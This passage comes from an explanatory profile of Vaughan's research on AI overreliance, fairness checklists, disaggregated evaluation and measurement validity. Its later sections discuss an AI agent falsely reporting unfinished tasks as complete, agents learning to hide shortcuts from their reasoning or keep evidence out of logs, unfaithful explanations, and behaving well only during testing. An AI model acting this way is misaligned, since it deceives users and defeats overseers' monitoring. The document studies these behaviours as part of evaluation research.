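With nothing added, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and almost five for wrong ones, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71 percent of participants wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 28 percent did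 if there was one.

Showing sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as designers hope. The benefit was modest, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. More careful people may also be more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Nearly two-thirds of the time, people who had opened a source still accepted the wrong answer, even though the sources were real, mostly accurate, and better than those that real products often cite.

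Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. The idea is reasonable, but the contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in some other way.

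The best design depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta at 50 percent, people averaged 52.6 percent correct with sources alone and 51.5 percent with sources and an explanation. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same for an assistant that was right 95 percent of the time, people would average about 71 percent with sources alone and 77 percent with both. But with both, they would also accept 77 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 68 percent with sources alone. The explanation is the better choice for trivia, but for drug doses a designer might leave it out to help people catch more of the rare errors. Acceptance rates would probably change with a better assistant, and Kim and colleagues call for research on this.

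Si, Goyal and colleagues found that explanations can save time, a benefit Vaughan's experiment did not measure directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), 80 crowd workers checked claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. They were about equally accurate with either, but faster with the explanations. However, they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did not significantly outperform those with a search engine. Adding explanations to search results brought no improvement over the search results alone.

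A warning that makes people reject wrong answers may make them reject right ones too, so reducing overreliance is not the same as achieving appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI advice. The experiment tested a constant disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and in some conditions people grew more confident after poor decisions about whether to rely on the AI. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists seven positive effects of such measures on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect. The gains that Vaughan and her co-authors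 found from hedging and sources are real but may not occur in every setting.

### From single answers to agents

The AI output in these experiments is old by the standards of late 2026. The code came from Codex in June 2022, the medical answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and Theta's answers from systems available in the summer of 2024. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Many also work as agents that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, so their users have much more to check than a single answer.

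Vaughan turned to agents in 2024. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, which she wrote with Gagan Bansal, Eric Horvitz and others, identifies 12 problems in how people and agents communicate. Some concern how users tell an agent what to achieve, which preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time. Others concern information for the user, including how to help people verify what the agent did and how much detail to give them. The rest affect communication in both directions.

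The apartment experiments are relevant to how much detail an AI agent should show its users. A complete log of the agent's actions would be transparent in the same way as the eight-feature formula, and a user reading it could just as easily overlook the one step that matters. A short summary is easier to read but may leave that step out.

More recent evidence comes from outside Vaughan's group. Assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before starting a task, which addresses one of the problems on her list, learning the user's preferences. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affected 180 people making everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. Each person received one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their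 preferences and then followed their answers. It might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that matched their answer but missed the one-week deadline for installation.

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss errors concerning parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Yet 143 of the 180 participants had said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation, because the two came together. It also used prepared answers, and a typical session lasted 17 minutes.

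The percentages in Vaughan's experiments almost certainly don't carry over to the AI of 2026, because the experiments used questions chosen to be difficult and, in the two studies with Kim, an AI that was wrong half the time. But people's tendency to accept output that looks helpful and complete without examining it closely probably does carry over. The clarifying questions had that effect in late 2026, just as explanations had two years earlier. Better models could make the problem worse, because people who rarely meet an error have less reason to keep checking, and a wrong answer that doesn't contradict itself is harder to spot. But accepting everything is also more sensible when nearly everything is right, and the total number of errors that get through may well fall.

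Checking an agent's work also takes much more effort. Theta's users spent between one and one and a half minutes on a typical question, and most still didn't open a link. Properly checking the result of several hours of an agent's work might take a person an hour or more. None of these experiments tested that situation. To test it, researchers would have to hide a rare mistake in one of many steps and see whether the person responsible for the work found it before acting on the result.

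## How does she connect fairness and evaluation to AI safety?

Vaughan treats safety as one property of a responsible AI system, alongside fairness, reliability and transparency. In the 2020 interview with Radical AI, she said she tries to avoid the word "ethics" when describing this work. The word prompts some listeners to ask which philosophical tradition she comes from, which is seldom what she wants to discuss with people who build systems. It also implies a judgment about those people, so they get defensive and reply that of course their work is ethical, or that ethics isn't their job. Hardly anyone objects to using a tool responsibly, and she finds it easier to move from there to specific principles. She admitted that the principles are vague too, and that people could debate what fairness means for hours without making progress.

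Her choice of word is practical, but a goal that nobody objects to doesn't commit anyone to much. And some of the hardest decisions about a product are value judgments, whatever a company calls them. A fairness checklist that Vaughan helped design includes ethical questions about whether a team's system should exist at all, and whom it will give power to and take power from.

She treats transparency as a requirement for other principles. She told Radical AI that a system can't be reliable, trustworthy or fair unless its developers, its users and the people it affects all have at least a basic understanding of how it works. She had just named safety among these goals, so the argument presumably applies to it too.

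### Warnings, not certificates

Vaughan's first projects on fairness were theoretical. She decided she was comfortable using mathematical models to show what can go wrong in a machine-learning system, but not to define algorithms that are "provably fair". Every model simplifies the world, and she thought too much simplification could do harm on a subject this important.

Suppose a lender proves that its algorithm approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from two groups. The proof depends on a definition of "creditworthy", perhaps one based on past repayments. If one group defaulted more often because it was given worse loan terms, the records understate how creditworthy its members are. The lender then turns away people who would have repaid, even though the proof is correct. A less realistic model can still justify a warning. If an algorithm goes wrong even under simple, favorable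 assumptions, its developers have good reason to look for the same fault in practice.

Safety tests have a similar asymmetry. One dangerous answer proves that a model can give dangerous answers, but a model that has given a thousand harmless answers may still give a dangerous one.

### The fairness checklist

In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), Vaughan and Hanna Wallach recalled learning that fairness metrics weren't what engineers needed. They had hired a doctoral student, Ken Holstein, to work on designing fairness software, and he began by interviewing practitioners. Many of the practitioners' systems didn't make the kind of prediction the metrics applied to, and teams had trouble collecting the sensitive personal data the metrics required. The group dropped its original plan and published a paper on the gap between research and practice.

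Madaio, Stark and colleagues then developed their AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, as described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They had learned from aviation and surgery that people misuse or ignore checklists designed without their input. Pilots, for example, had skipped items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions. Most existing AI checklists also used yes-or-no questions, which treated fairness as a matter of compliance. Madaio and colleagues preferred the approach used in structural engineering, where a checklist makes sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including some that nobody could have listed in advance.

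The researchers held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, in which participants put sticky notes on a draft checklist to suggest changes and colored dots on items that would be easy or hard to carry out. They found that fairness work depended mostly on committed individuals acting without a formal process. Participants thought a checklist could give those people some backing if it fitted their team's routines and the company's culture supported it. According to Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI* (2020), the researchers left out numerical thresholds so that teams wouldn't tick boxes without thinking.

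The finished document, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, warns that nobody can guarantee fairness. It covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to its revision after launch, and several items would suit a safety checklist equally well. It tells teams to consider hostile uses of the system, design a way to roll it back or shut it down, and agree before launch on how they will decide when to do so. It also repeatedly tells them to "consider aborting development" if they can't reduce a potential harm.

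The checklist overlaps only partly with AI safety. Shutdown here means withdrawing a product that is hurting people, and the checklist assumes that the company can switch it off. Researchers who worry about loss of control question that assumption. The study also recorded what practitioners wanted from a checklist but didn't measure whether their products became fairer. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by the same group (Madaio, Chen and colleagues), looks at how teams adapt the checklist, because general-purpose resources can be too unspecific to use as is.

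### A good average and a failing group

The checklist includes breaking down user test results by group. This is a form of disaggregated evaluation, or reporting performance separately for different groups of people or conditions. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), which Vaughan co-wrote, examines how practitioners do this. One of her examples of unfairness is speech recognition, which works worse for people with certain accents or with disabilities that affect their speech. The table gives invented results for 10,000 spoken requests.

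| Speakers | Requests | Understood correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common accents | 9,000 | 8,730 | 97% |
| Less common accents | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Speech disabilities | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,560 | 95.6% |

The average accuracy is high, but the system misunderstands almost half of the requests from people with speech disabilities. An update could make this worse and still raise the average. For example, if accuracy rose to 98 percent for common accents and fell to 45 percent for people with speech disabilities, the average would rise to 96.3 percent.

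Small groups are hard to measure, however. The 55 percent figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 200 requests, but the margin would be about 22 points with only 20. According to the checklist, people who belong to several groups at once may face the greatest risk. They also usually have the fewest examples in the data.

By extension, a safety team could break down its results by type of request. A model that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests overall might refuse only 60 percent of those written in a rarely tested language. Attackers can choose to write in that language, so the overall average is even less useful for judging safety than for judging fairness.

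### From a vague concept to a measurement

Breaking down a score helps little if the test measures the wrong thing. Wallach, Desai and 18 colleagues, including Vaughan, argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI poses the kind of measurement problem social scientists face when they study democracy or ideology, which nobody can observe directly. The approach draws on Wallach's earlier work in computational social science.

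Their main example is text that demeans social groups:

1. The starting point is a "background concept", which includes everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The evaluators narrow this to an explicit definition. They might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of language patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. A text's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it.
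3. They build a measuring instrument, for example a set of guidelines and a team of trained annotators who count the patterns.
4. They apply the instrument to a sample of the system's output, and check that the measurements are valid before anyone uses them.

Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often jump from the first step to the third. For instance, two widely used tests of stereotyping relied on crowd workers without settling whether a true generalization counts as a stereotype. An explicit definition would also let people without technical training argue about what a test should cover. People with disabilities, for example, might point out that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational".

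Testers can try the same steps on deception by AI agents, a common concern in AI safety. Suppose they define deception as telling the user that a task is finished when the agent's log shows that it isn't. Their instrument is a reviewer who compares each final message with the log. In 500 coding tasks, some of them impossible, the reviewer finds 40 false reports, a rate of 8 percent. But in 30 of them, the failure came early in a very long log, and the agent may have lost track of it. If the definition requires the agent to have just encountered the failure, the rate is 2 percent. Two companies could publish these different rates for identical behavior, and readers would wrongly conclude that one agent was more honest.

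Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of validity. Applied to the invented test, they lead to these questions:

| Kind of validity | Question about the deception test |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look reasonable to a colleague? |
| Content | Does it cover the main forms of deception, including reports that are true but misleading? |
| Convergent | Do its results agree with those of another trusted test of deception? |
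| Discriminant | Do its results differ from those of a test of plain incompetence? |
| Hypothesis | Do they confirm something already known, such as that false reports are more common on impossible tasks? |
| Predictive | Do they predict something outside the test, such as how often users have to redo the work? |
| Consequential | What happens once companies use the test? Might agents learn to keep evidence out of the log? |

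The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish that tests built this way predict harm better. It also gives no rule for when a measurement is valid enough, except that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence. It concedes that getting researchers to adopt the method will take a lot of work.

### Rubrics written with the people concerned

Wortman Vaughan lists the balance between human participation and automation in evaluation among her research interests. She and her co-authors explored it in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026). They asked 27 people what makes a picture of a culturally important object appropriate. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, nine were from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community considered two objects, such as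 a guide cane or a traditional racing boat.

The researchers turned the answers into short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to pass. A guide cane, for example, needs white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write its own criteria. Its list for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

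They then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the communities' criteria to 300 new images. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 78 to 88 percent of the images, depending on the object. For the Pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu, overall agreement was 78 percent, but the annotator had judged only 18 percent of those images appropriate, and GPT-4o agreed on just 22 percent of these. It rejected most of the inappropriate images but failed to recognize most of the appropriate ones. GPT-4o was also reliable on whether a cane was white (98 percent agreement) but not on whether braille cells were valid (39 percent).

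These results matter for safety because developers also use AI models to judge whether other models' output is harmful. If one output in 100 is harmful, a model that labels every output safe will agree with a perfect human reviewer 99 percent of the time.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but deciding what to measure would still be difficult. Workshop participants disagreed with one another on a third of the images, and the researchers left out the most disputed criteria, a choice they admit could favor dominant views. They also acknowledge that nobody could run such workshops for the thousands of communities that a global product affects. They suggest having a model draft the criteria and community members check them, with fuller workshops where the draft is badly wrong.

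### What she has said about safety

Wortman Vaughan's most direct published remarks on safety are in the 2023 roadmap. Liao and Wortman Vaughan observed that safety and control had become central topics in work on language models while the role of transparency was "less emphasized". They argued that people need to understand a model to steer it. "Control" here mostly means that users and other stakeholders can influence what a system does, which is a much broader and more everyday idea than preventing an AI system from escaping human control.

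In the roadmap, Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe alignment as an effort to make a model more usable or safe, for example by training it on human preferences or having it criticize its own output against written principles. Because this training can govern how a model behaves, they wanted companies to disclose it so that the public and regulators could examine it. They also called for shared practices for conducting red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and for reporting the results. Companies were doing a lot of red teaming but had published little about it, so outsiders couldn't fully understand the risks.

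In the podcast that Microsoft Research released on December 1, 2025, Wallach asked Vaughan what she was excited about. Vaughan, who calls herself a natural pessimist, described the most optimistic future she could imagine, in which AI helps people flourish, deepens their thinking and protects their ability to make their own decisions. She didn't expect this to happen by default, and said people would have to design for it.

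Most of the risks she named were to the people who use AI. In the short term, they may rely on wrong output, lose some of their independence and produce less varied ideas. Over a longer period, they may lose skills or never develop them, as some pilots have through dependence on autopilot. She also mentioned "loss of joy", when people hand over the parts of an activity they enjoyed. She wanted better measurement and guidance for both builders and users. She had begun with overreliance partly because it is relatively easy to measure. She considered it an open question how to measure AI's effect on a whole population's critical thinking over many years.

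In the podcast, Vaughan didn't discuss catastrophic risk, loss of human control over AI or a pause in its development. The roadmap's list of risks ranges from biased and false output to environmental damage and lost jobs, but it also omits loss of human control. These omissions don't show what she thinks about such dangers. Though she didn't make the connection, her concern about lost skills is relevant to safety because people who can no longer do a task will struggle to check an AI's work on it.

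### Stated reasons and real reasons

The roadmap's discussion of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how a model produced its output, is more closely connected to current safety work. Liao and Wortman Vaughan reproduce an example from an early version of GPT-4. Asked to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, the model used the masculine noun and said it did so because the masculine is usually the default. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default is feminine. But in a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine noun and again cited a masculine default.

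Liao and Wortman Vaughan also cited an experiment on step-by-step reasoning in which researchers put a bias into the prompt. The bias strongly influenced the model's answers, but the model's written reasoning systematically omitted it. They concluded that unfaithful explanations can do more harm than good if people accept them without scrutiny. There was no agreed measure of faithfulness, and they thought the level required should depend on the purpose, as with transparency in general.

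They were concerned about people who ask a chatbot to explain itself. The problem is more serious when a safety team reads an agent's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating or planning something harmful, a use the roadmap doesn't discuss. Suppose a company penalizes an agent in training whenever its reasoning mentions an improper shortcut. The agent may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or just to stop mentioning them. Someone who reads only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened, so the company would have to compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

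### Failures that users cannot see

In most of Vaughan's experiments, researchers show people an AI system's output and record how they respond. Someone worried about catastrophic harm could object that ordinary users may never see the worst failures. An agent might behave well during testing and badly later. A person who wants help with a weapon will not report the system for giving it. Studies of how people rely on AI for medical answers or apartment prices would detect neither problem.

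But Vaughan's work also covers developers and auditors, whose job is to find faults that users miss. Before a company releases a model, somebody has to decide whether the test results are good enough, and experts can misread evidence too. In the study with Kaur, data scientists missed more than half of the planted problems on average, even though they had charts that could have revealed them. A safety team could miss problems in an agent's logs in the same way, and experiments like hers could measure how often that happens.

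This answers the objection only for failures that leave some evidence. If a model's output, logs and written reasoning all look normal, studying how people read them won't reveal the fault. Someone first has to find a technical way to detect it.
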